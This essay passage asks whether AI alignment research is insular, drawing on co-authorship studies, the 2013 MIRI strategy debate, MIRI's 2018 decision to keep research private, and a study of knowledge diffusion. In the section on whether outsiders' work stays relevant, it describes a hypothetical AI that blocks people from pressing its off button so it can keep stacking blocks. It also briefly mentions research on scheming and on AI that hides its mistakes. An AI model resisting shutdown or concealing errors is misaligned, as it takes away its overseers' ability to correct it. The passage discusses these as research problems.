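Co-authorship could help to answer that question, but the main co-authorship study compares AI safety with AI ethics, not with machine learning as a whole. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords drawn from surveys of the two fields, then used a language model to check whether each matching paper was really about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

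They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of keywords from both lists. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They classed the 2,874 papers that scored exactly 1 as pure safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed. They scored each author by combining the scores of all that author's papers.

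Roytburg and Miller then took the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers and linked any two who had co-written one. Of these links, 83.1 per cent joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. If people chose their co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be roughly half.

The method itself produces some of this separation. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and raises both their safety scores, so co-authors will tend to have similar scores. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had mixed scores. The published percentages are consistent only if every link is either within one field or between the two, so the calculation must have left these authors out or assigned them to one field. They are the people most likely to connect safety with ethics, and the gap might look smaller if they had their own category.

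Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 88.1 per cent of these chains, and the best-connected 1 per cent, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent. (The abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the connections to 5 per cent of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.)

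In most co-author networks, a few prolific people connect many of the others, so this pattern is largely not specific to safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 per cent were still on 86.4 per cent of the chains. The difference from the result with the real labels is statistically significant but small.

They then tested the effect of removing the best-connected authors. With 100 removed, the share of chains that ran through the top 1 per cent fell to zero, which they take as a sign that the connection between the fields is fragile. It fell to zero in the randomised networks too, so the drop has more to do with networks in general than with safety and ethics. The change in who works with whom is more informative.

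| Authors removed | Links within one field | Chains through the top 5% of authors | The same, with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

Removing the 200 best-connected authors reduces the share of links that cross between safety and ethics from 17 per cent to about 10 per cent. These authors therefore account for a disproportionate share of the connections between the two fields. Papers are less divided by field than authors are, since only 71.2 per cent of the links between papers that share an author are within one field. A person who writes a safety paper with one group and an ethics paper with another connects the two papers, even if the groups never meet.

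The overall distance between AI safety and AI ethics is moderate. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels.

Safety and ethics researchers also study different topics with different methods, which gives them fewer occasions to work together. Silva and Oduro found that 78 per cent of ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, but only 11 per cent of safety papers do. About 10 per cent of ethics papers include studies of people, compared with 1 per cent of safety papers.

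This network can't show whether alignment researchers work with the rest of machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller left out the conference papers that were not about safety or ethics, about 94 per cent of the total. A safety researcher who had written ten papers on image recognition with people from outside the field would look no better connected than one who had written none. The network also includes only people who publish at these conferences, so it leaves out alignment researchers who post only on forums, who are probably the most isolated.

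### A close community and its critics

Sociologists call a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge an epistemic community. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues applied the term to AI safety. According to a summary by Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), they examined online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions. Earlier writers based their descriptions of the field's close networks and jargon on this study.

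Reading groups, forums, career advice and jobs at AI companies reinforce one another. A computer science student might join a campus reading group, find the forums, choose a career on the advice of people there, and then join an AI company while still reading forum posts about how to make its models safer. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which a cryptocurrency billionaire financed until his exchange went bankrupt, also gave grants to many projects that strengthened the community.

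The same study suggests that a close-knit community can have wide influence. Its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed and her colleagues think this ensures them a continuing say in public debate about AI. But people can bring an idea to a new workplace without persuading anyone there, and ideas can influence policy without researchers adopting them. Ahmed and her colleagues did not examine other fields in the same depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, particle physics.

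Transformer's article on insularity argues that the field's closeness harms its research. When funders, researchers and their friends live and work in the same few buildings, they may mistake agreement for truth, and a few ideas can dominate the field's priorities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blames it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers around them. The article also quotes researchers who compare work on scheming with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They worry that people who already fear rogue AI will read too much into a model's behaviour, especially because most of the papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors.

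One reader replied in the comments on Transformer that most participants in the MATS training programme publish at a main conference, and that those who don't are doing research that academics don't find interesting. The same reader pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had courted academics with a conference and a £15 million grant round, which could fund only half of the projects the institute wanted to support. Another reader called the criticism a few years out of date, because training organisations now recruit well beyond the rationalist and effective altruist circles where they began, and doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison.

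A third defended insularity, arguing that every fast-moving field is a bubble and that academic habits would only slow this one down. Others agreed with the article, including someone who runs a safety research programme and thinks the community spends too little time checking its assumptions.

The replies give no source for the claim about MATS, though the claim fits the rise in conference papers. They also answer only part of the criticism. New recruits make the community larger and perhaps more varied, but they could still all learn from the same mentors and compete for the same grants. Outside reviewers do assess the conference papers, which is a real change for work that once appeared only on forums. According to the article, interest is also growing inside universities. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" there, and MATS applications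 have risen about twentyfold in three years. But those applicants are joining the community, and the criticism is about what happens to ideas once people are inside it.

(A later article, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, extends the charge of insularity to relations with the general public, which is a different matter from whether other researchers use the work.)

### Alignment research under other names

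The researcher Gavin Leech argued in about 2020 that academics may already do a great deal of alignment research without calling it that. At the time, the people who worked on alignment explicitly were mostly part of the effective altruism community. Only 94 people had posted on the AI Alignment Forum since late 2018, and he knew of 37 who worked on alignment full-time. Academic AI was much larger than this dedicated field, and some of it dealt with robustness, transparency and other subjects that could also help with more advanced systems.

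Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then estimated the share of their work that was relevant to alignment:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes present systems safer. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with present safety, and SL is the fraction of present safety research that will also help with far more advanced AI. The formula therefore counts present safety research if it will also help with far more advanced AI, and capabilities research only if it meets that condition and also helps with present safety.

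Suppose, using illustrative values rather than Leech's, that C is 0.9, S is 0.05, and CS and SL are both 0.1. The relevant share is then 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.014, or 1,260 of 90,000 academics. Leech also assumed that research which only happens to be relevant is worth 80 per cent less than research aimed at alignment. Academia would therefore contribute the equivalent of 252 dedicated researchers, more than twice the roughly 110 in a survey of the field's output in 2019.

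The result depends almost entirely on SL, the share of present safety research that will help with advanced AI. If SL is only 1 per cent, academia's figure falls from 252 to 25, and the dedicated field contributes over four times as much. Leech had little confidence in his numbers, and he knew that headcounts are a poor measure of intellectual progress. But he thought his estimate was conservative in other ways, because he left out industry and counted university centres that specialise in alignment as part of the dedicated field.

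Critics in the comments mostly attacked the 80 per cent discount. One thought that alignment needs focused attention, and that people with other goals will seldom help with its core problems. This commenter estimated that the dedicated community does about 70 per cent of the valuable work. With the illustrative numbers above, that would mean discounting the academics' work by about 96 per cent. The commenter also noted that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, but had judged two results from the dedicated field in a single year more significant.

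Other objections were about particular subjects. Someone who had reviewed methods for explaining AI decisions thought that over 90 per cent of that research did little to show how models work inside. Another commenter discussed formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets a specification. These methods are of little use for alignment so far, because nobody can write down a specification for "does not manipulate people". The same commenter argued that most academic research speeds up AI development at least as much as it makes AI safer, whereas dedicated safety research mostly helps safety.

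A commenter who was installing AI systems in hospital radiology departments also supported Leech's view. The commenter reported that the systems failed on unfamiliar images, and argued that every company with such a product had a strong commercial reason to fix this. Leech expected academics to eventually do more safety research than the dedicated community, and the conference counts since 2020 have moved in that direction.

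Even if Leech's estimate is right, it does not show that alignment ideas have reached academia. A statistician who has studied robustness for twenty years may be helping with alignment without having adopted anything from alignment researchers. If the estimate is right, alignment researchers could also gain by reading more of what academics publish, as the language researchers who complain about rediscovered methods have been saying.

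### Why the definition decides the verdict

Whether alignment looks isolated depends heavily on what counts as alignment research. Silva and Oduro assigned each safety paper one main topic, so their figures can illustrate several definitions with the same 69,290 papers.

| What counts | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of more capable AI, agent foundations, scheming, AI control, and models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them | 169 | 0.2% |
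| The above and alignment training | 567 | 0.8% |
| All research that Silva and Oduro class as safety | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Safety and ethics together | 6,408 | 9.2% |

The first row contains the problems most specific to the alignment community. About one in 400 of the papers that the ten conferences accepted over six years addressed these problems. This is a lower limit, because a paper that uses interpretability to detect scheming might count only as interpretability. Still, the figure supports the critics, since the mainstream conferences have published little on the questions that set alignment apart.

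If alignment research includes alignment training and interpretability, the field looks much better integrated, because these are now ordinary subjects at machine learning conferences. But this broader definition also covers people who want a more agreeable chatbot or a more efficient model and have no interest in alignment. The field can then seem to reach more and more researchers simply because more papers fit the definition.

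The last row comes close to the simple view that Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss, which counts all work to reduce harm from AI as AI safety. On that view, ethics researchers already work on AI safety, so the gap that Roytburg and Miller measured lies within the field. It would then be odd to cite their study as evidence that safety is cut off from other researchers.

People sometimes define alignment research by who does it, for instance as whatever the alignment community's organisations and forums produce. This makes the field insular almost by definition, since an outsider who solves an alignment problem either doesn't count or becomes an insider. It would be fairer to define the field by its problems, then check what the researchers who wrote papers on those problems had published before. If many had come from other parts of machine learning and had never written with an established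 alignment researcher, the ideas would have travelled further than critics who call the field insular think.

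## The argument over whether alignment researchers can win wider engagement

Mainstream conferences have published little on the problems specific to alignment, but this alone is not enough reason for alignment researchers to spend time trying to change it. They would most like outsiders to produce new technical work, which is harder to get than attention or citations. The case for seeking it depends on four premises: outsiders could do useful work on alignment, alignment researchers can get them to try, the resulting work will still be relevant to alignment, and the benefits will exceed the harms, such as faster progress towards dangerous AI. If any of these is false, the effort will be wasted or do more harm than good.

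In October 2013, five people argued about the first two premises at a meeting on the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, defended the institute's approach. Their critics were Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoc in biophysics there who later co-founded Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript, so we can compare some of what they expected with what happened.

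### Whether outsiders could do useful work

Yudkowsky doubted that academics would make much progress on "Friendly AI", MIRI's name for AI with goals that are safe for humanity. In his experience, people who thought of a way to make AI safe rarely asked how it could fail. Computer security specialists, by contrast, learn to routinely attack their own designs.

Karnofsky had a simpler explanation, that people hadn't thought hard about the subject because they didn't take it seriously. He believed that academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", a willingness to choose problems by how much they matter. He expected good academics who came to work on Friendly AI, for whatever reason, to criticise their ideas about it as they do in their own fields. In his view, people who dabbled in other new subjects had also said stupid things, and the quality of thought had improved once those subjects gained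 some credibility.

Amodei thought Yudkowsky's argument was circular because all the evidence that other people lacked the necessary skills came from Friendly AI, which almost nobody had studied for long. When Amodei asked for an example from another subject, Yudkowsky gave none and said he trusted his observation more than any theory of what caused it. Steinhardt added that people shouldn't judge newcomers by their specific proposals for at least their first 100 hours. He said that would be like judging Yudkowsky by how well he could program a machine learning algorithm.

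Yudkowsky later softened his position. He said he had not been especially self-critical when he started, but had assumed the problem was very hard and so expected his early ideas to be wrong. Newcomers could probably learn to make the same assumption, whereas a rare talent for self-criticism would be much harder to teach.

The transcript also shows that outsiders could tell alignment researchers about developments that are well known in a neighbouring field, which a group that talks mainly to itself can miss. Yudkowsky thought that neural networks had "lost" to other methods, and Steinhardt had to tell him that they were "the hottest thing around". Most of the systems that alignment researchers study today are neural networks.

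They also disagreed about whether ordinary AI researchers would ever need to work on giving an AI the right goals. Steinhardt expected them to, because people would want AI to do things that they could not specify by hand. He mentioned research in which a system inferred drivers' goals from how they drove. But he knew of nobody working on the general problem, and Yudkowsky expected this to still be true in 30 years. The main paper behind RLHF appeared less than four years later. Steinhardt was right that people would want AI to do such things, though alignment researchers did much of the work on RLHF. Yudkowsky could fairly say that RLHF does not solve the problem he had in mind.

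Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both thought Friendly AI was extremely hard, but they drew opposite conclusions. Karnofsky concluded that a small team trained by Yudkowsky had no chance, and that the subject had to become a large academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky replied that he could not picture this ending well, because if everyone learned how to build a safe AI, somebody would probably have learned how to build an unsafe one years earlier.

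### How to get academics to try

Well into the meeting, Muehlhauser said he was confused by the idea that they disagreed about approaching academics, because this was already a large part of his job. MIRI held research workshops, and Yudkowsky had just given a lecture at MIT. The dispute was therefore partly about which academics to approach and how. Steinhardt wasn't sure that mathematicians, whom MIRI hoped to attract, had the best skills for the problem. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention.

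Amodei argued that MIRI only had to explain in plain English what the problem was and why it mattered, and that academics were smart enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky said this might work, but he didn't expect it to, and finding out would take resources. He thought he would have to solve most of a problem himself before anyone else took it up. In MIRI's summary of the disagreements, he puts the necessary share at 50 or 80 per cent.

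Steinhardt agreed with Amodei that a description in English was enough, but he granted that Yudkowsky's method would draw more engagement. Many researchers would take on a mostly solved problem because they could get a paper out of it with little effort.

This method brings little help. Suppose MIRI could solve ten problems a year alone. If it had to solve 80 per cent of each problem before handing it to outsiders, it could prepare 12.5 a year, so outsiders would add at most a quarter to its output. If it had to solve only half of each problem, they could double its output. If a plain description took only 5 per cent of the work, MIRI could prepare 200 problems a year, though it would need many more willing outsiders. A low response to plain descriptions could therefore be worth more than a high response to nearly finished problems. Outsiders who become interested may also start to find their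 own problems, which MIRI would not have to prepare.

MIRI's main example of a carefully prepared problem was the Löbian obstacle. It concerns an AI that will build an improved successor only if it can prove that the successor will be safe. The successor will also act on what it can prove, so the first AI has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this impossible if both use the same consistent system of proof. The theorem says that if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. An AI that could prove that conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

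Yudkowsky valued this problem because it was "crisp enough that other people can work on" it, though he thought a real AI might be built in a way that never ran into it. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that it was not a big obstacle, and had always taken him to mean that it was a small one. Although Steinhardt had only skimmed the paper, he was sympathetic and knew its author, and he had still misunderstood why MIRI was working on the problem. They cleared this up in conversation, as one would expect if people learn things from personal contact that papers leave out.

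Steinhardt and Muehlhauser talked again in January 2014, and MIRI (2014) published a paraphrased summary. Steinhardt suggested starting from the harm that badly engineered systems can do and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. MIRI would then not have to persuade anyone that an AI might improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people. He thought MIRI would do better to show researchers a clear "next core difficulty", preferably with a way to measure progress, because people tend to work on what they can evaluate.

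Muehlhauser had already drafted an article along these lines, but he had found many AI researchers reluctant to think about the long term. Some told him human-level AI was 300 years away, and then turned out never to have considered the evidence. Steinhardt didn't think the reluctance was unreasonable, because a researcher can see the next problem and work on it whether advanced AI is 20 years away or 100.

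Two years later, Steinhardt and Amodei put much of this advice into practice when they co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper's place in the history of RLHF suggests that they were right about how to reach machine learning researchers. But the paper also broke the subject into problems that a machine learning laboratory could recognise, as well as explaining in English why people should care. Amodei's original claim that a good argument would be enough has much less support.

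### Foresight's quarrel with the chemists

Yudkowsky said that one precedent informed much of his strategy: "Foresight tried academic engagement and it didn't work." The Foresight Institute promoted the ideas of Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build things by putting molecules in place. Many computer scientists were enthusiastic, but according to MIT Technology Review, Drexler's ideas largely failed to win over mainstream scientists.

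Foresight may have failed to win over scientists because its ideas were wrong. Amodei looked at its ideas about reversible computing, which might let very small computers avoid overheating, and found nothing convincing. If chemists had similar reasons for rejecting assemblers, the episode shows only that scientists reject claims they don't believe.

Muehlhauser later offered a different explanation in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He found that supporters of molecular nanotechnology had appealed to the public before doing much technical work, and had disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. The same happened in cryonics, the practice of freezing people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In both cases, advocates and neighbouring scientists became opponents, which may have stunted the new field's growth. On this reading,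 Foresight's experience is a reason to avoid this particular kind of outreach.

The best-known opponent was the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented a debate between the two men. According to the Foresight Institute, Smalley feared that public worries about the dangers of nanotechnology would threaten the field's government funding. This is one side's account of its opponent's motives, but if it is correct, alignment researchers should expect similar hostility from scientists whose funding their warnings threaten.

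But Smalley also said that Drexler's book had made him take an active interest in nanotechnology, according to Engineering & Science (2005). Foresight's publicity had therefore helped draw an eminent chemist to the subject, though he rejected its central idea. Whether "it didn't work" is true depends on whether Foresight wanted chemists to study very small machines or to agree with Drexler about them.

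Other new fields did much better. Muehlhauser found that the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, often work. His most detailed case is bioethics. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent only $10–20 million on bioethics in its first decade or so, and thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the philanthropists.

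It's less clear that alignment could grow in the same way. American doctors had neglected medical ethics, so philosophers and theologians could take over the subject without first persuading doctors to study it. An alignment method is useful only if the people who build AI systems use it, and machine learning researchers still do that work themselves. Muehlhauser also chose his cases partly because good sources were available, and fields that died out early probably leave fewer histories. His study is a good reason not to give up because of Foresight, but we can't use it to estimate how often such efforts succeed.

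### Waiting for a watershed

Researchers may become interested without any persuasion. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky described a theory that people would one day agree that advanced AI was imminent, and that everyone would then take the problem seriously. Amodei said he had proposed this theory himself. Karnofsky thought it might be true, but did not believe such agreement was the only way for academics to become interested.

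A sudden change of this kind should be visible in what researchers work on. The closest thing to a watershed so far is probably the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers at large conferences rose about eightfold between 2023 and 2025, as the theory predicts, but few of those papers dealt with the problems most specific to alignment. Researchers did turn to safety as AI became more impressive, but mostly to the parts close to their existing work.

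Interest had also begun to grow before ChatGPT. MIRI (2018) says that concern about AI risk spread among machine learning scientists only after the people who were worried had worked out their ideas well enough to discuss them without talking nonsense. It cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of this clearer thinking. MIRI has a stake in this explanation, because it specialised in working out such ideas. Its account is still a reminder that a watershed like ChatGPT helps only if researchers who become worried can find something sensible to read.

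Getting people to worry about AI risk is much easier than getting them to do technical work on it. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey thought that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, but most also knew nothing about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. After an accident, politicians can hold hearings and executives can sign an open letter within days without learning anything about that problem.

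Finding out whether an accident had led to new technical work would require counting the researchers who published on alignment for the first time in the following year or two. Counting papers would not be enough, because their number was already growing so fast that a further rise might only continue the trend. This test cannot yet be applied to events in the summer of 2026, because researchers had already written most of that year's conference papers by then.

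Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat worse than the last, that people could plot on a chart. He thought the serious problems would appear only once an AI could improve itself, when it would be too late to learn from them. Karnofsky was less worried about a late start. He expected many of the hardest problems to become easier once researchers had more advanced AI to experiment on, and thought it odd to try to solve them by pure theory beforehand.

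Even if a watershed is coming, what people do beforehand could determine what happens afterwards. Bioethicists had been writing about medical ethics for years before American courts and government commissions began to need advice in the 1970s. They were the obvious people to ask, and their early views had a lasting effect on the law. Alignment researchers who have prepared problems, courses and mentors would be in a similar position if many machine learning researchers suddenly wanted to help.

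### Whether the work would still be about alignment

Outsiders might do excellent work that turns out to address a different problem. An example came up at the end of the 2013 meeting, when Yudkowsky asked for an AI that has no reason to stop people from switching it off, and still has none after it modifies itself. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input at regular intervals and halts if the input is 1. He was fairly sure that computer scientists who verify software had already solved something very similar.

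But this leaves out why the problem is hard. Suppose an AI wants to build the highest possible stack of red blocks. Switching it off would leave the stack lower, so it has a reason to put its hand in front of the off button. Steinhardt's program would halt once the button was pressed, but nothing in it would keep the AI from blocking someone reaching for the button. After several more attempts to state the problem, Steinhardt said he understood what Yudkowsky wanted but thought researchers should solve other problems first.

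Steinhardt was able and willing, and the problem was described in plain English, yet he began by solving a different one that his own field already knew how to handle. Someone who understood the original problem had to point this out, and that kind of help is hard to provide to hundreds of people. If he had read the problem in a paper, he might have written up his first answer and moved on.

Muehlhauser told Steinhardt in 2014 that he had seen the same difficulty at MIRI's workshops. People who treated the problems as interesting puzzles could work all day on something that looked very close to what MIRI needed but had no value for Friendly AI. The participants who contributed most asked how an AI would use the result. Muehlhauser concluded that he still had to get researchers to care about the purpose of the work. Most developers later adopted RLHF for their own reasons, which gives his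 worry some support.

Steinhardt replied that this would matter less for some subjects than for others. Program synthesis, in which software writes other software to meet a formal specification, is obviously connected to safety, but Steinhardt doubted that decision theory was relevant at all. His doubt points to a weakness in Muehlhauser's evidence. MIRI's own staff decided which contributions were valuable, so people who shared MIRI's view were bound to look more useful. An outsider who disagreed with that view might have been right and still been judged less useful.

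MIRI's attempts to make problems easier for others to work on could also make them less relevant. Yudkowsky chose the Löbian obstacle because other people could work on it, while admitting that it might never matter for a real AI. An alignment researcher who turns a vague worry into a precise question has to leave something out, which may be what made the worry important. Ngo makes a similar complaint about translating alignment ideas into machine-learning terms, though in this case MIRI's own mathematicians did the translating.

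Steinhardt's solution was to order problems from those of current systems to those of systems a few decades away, and to work upwards. He accepted that the easier problems might need entirely different work from the harder ones. Muehlhauser thought that this would be common. If engineers find a fault in a self-driving car, they can turn it off, change it and test it again, but an AI that can improve itself may prevent this. He was more hopeful about mathematical proof. Programmers had already proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, was correct, and had then run unproven software on top of it. Muehlhauser could imagine a future AI in which a proven core made the decisions and unproven parts handled vision and movement.

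The third premise therefore seems more plausible for some kinds of alignment research than for others. Someone who tests whether a coding assistant hides its mistakes will learn something about deception even if they only want better software. But an outsider who works on a theory of agents for its mathematical interest could easily prove a theorem that nobody in alignment needs.

### MIRI's decision to withhold its research

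Wider engagement could also do harm. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that the more substantive disagreement might be about whether to work on the problem in public, because somebody could use knowledge about safe AI to build unsafe AI. Yudkowsky thought only about 10 per cent of the work on Friendly AI would concern its goals. The other 90 per cent would go into building the rest of the AI so carefully that it kept those goals as it improved. Much of the knowledge gained from that work might also be useful to people who wanted a powerful AI and were not worried about what it did.

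In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. The announcement, which Nate Soares wrote with other MIRI staff, says that MIRI aimed to make progress on alignment itself, not to influence machine learning or build up the field. Plenty of others were already doing outreach. MIRI wanted to become less confused about basic ideas such as what it means for an AI to optimise for something.

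Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain the danger of publishing alignment research. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the rounding errors in a computer's calculation could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery like this would be safe to publish. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, although nobody who first studied it could have foreseen this. If an insight into alignment resembled probability theory, publishing it might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight one had.

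He also had more ordinary reasons. MIRI's researchers were avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they said they could think more freely in closed meetings. Writing for outsiders took time, and few outsiders seemed to benefit, since people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why it had written them.

Soares expected working in private to have substantial drawbacks for MIRI. It would be harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and MIRI would lose chances to work with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems. MIRI would also do less to speed up research elsewhere, though this did not worry him much. The benefits are hard to check from outside. Researchers may well feel freer when they work in private, but one reason could be that nobody there is likely to tell them they are wrong.

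The argument against publishing is strongest for the kind of work MIRI did, because a new theory of how to build AI could plausibly make AI more powerful. It is harder to see how a test that reveals deception, or a demonstration that a popular safety method fails, would do so. There is less reason to withhold results like these, and developers can't act on them if they never hear about them.

### When ideas stay in a narrow circle

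A large study of biomedical research suggests another danger in talking mainly to close colleagues. *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) followed 28,504 small subfields containing nearly 1.9 million papers. It used co-authorship to measure the social distance between the people who cited a subfield and the people who worked in it. If most of the citations came from people close to the subfield's own researchers, it had not spread far, even if it was cited often.

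They then looked for sudden drops in popularity by comparing each subfield's citations each year with those from two years earlier, and judging the change against the subfield's own history. They counted the steepest 0.5 per cent of falls as collapses if attention did not recover afterwards. By this definition, 4,480 of the subfields collapsed, or about 16 per cent.

Subfields that stayed in a narrow circle collapsed more often. Among the tenth of subfields that had spread least, 77.5 per cent had avoided a collapse twenty years after they began, compared with 90.9 per cent of the tenth that had spread most. After controlling for age, size, growth and total citations, Kang and colleagues found that a subfield one standard deviation below the average in social spread had 74 per cent higher odds of collapsing in a given year than one a standard deviation above it.

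Their main example is the claim that stem cells could repair the heart after a heart attack. One influential paper from Piero Anversa's group received more than half of its citations within five years, and the researchers who cited it later were no more distant from the group than those who cited it first. Researchers outside Anversa's network could not reproduce the findings, and his former institutions eventually recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data. An important early paper on cancer immunotherapy received only 12 per cent of its citations in its first five years, but gradually spread to more distant groups, and the research led to a Nobel Prize.

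This does not show that MIRI's policy was a mistake. Kang and colleagues studied published work that attracted a lot of attention and then lost it. Unpublished research has no citations to lose, so it can't collapse in their sense. The subfields they studied also began with papers by elite biomedical scientists, who are unusually likely to attract attention early. Kang and colleagues say that small, close networks may be crucial for starting risky projects, and Soares described MIRI in much the same way. In their plain-language summary, also called *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, they leave the application to other sciences for later work.

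The study also doesn't show that wider publicity would save an idea. Many of the narrow subfields may have failed to spread because distant researchers tried their ideas and found that they didn't work. In that case, the same weakness limited their spread and later caused their collapse. Publicity might have made them collapse sooner, which would have been better for science but not for their supporters.

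One part of the explanation probably does carry over to alignment. A close group of researchers tends to share assumptions, methods and equipment, so its members can all make the same mistake, which outsiders who work differently are more likely to find. This applies best to the popular parts of alignment, such as interpretability, where many people publish experiments that others could try to repeat. If most of the researchers who build on a method were trained by the same few mentors, its popularity is weak evidence that it works. Before funding it further, grant-makers could check whether anyone unconnected to the original group has got the same result.

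Checking is harder for theoretical work like MIRI's, because there may be no experiment to repeat. A wrong definition of "optimisation" could go uncorrected for years among people who find it natural. MIRI's policy left it free to share a finding with chosen groups, so it could have asked a few logicians or computer scientists to check its work confidentially. That would provide some of the criticism that publication brings, with much less risk of helping somebody build a dangerous AI. But most academics need publications, and few are likely to spend months on a problem they aren't allowed to write about.
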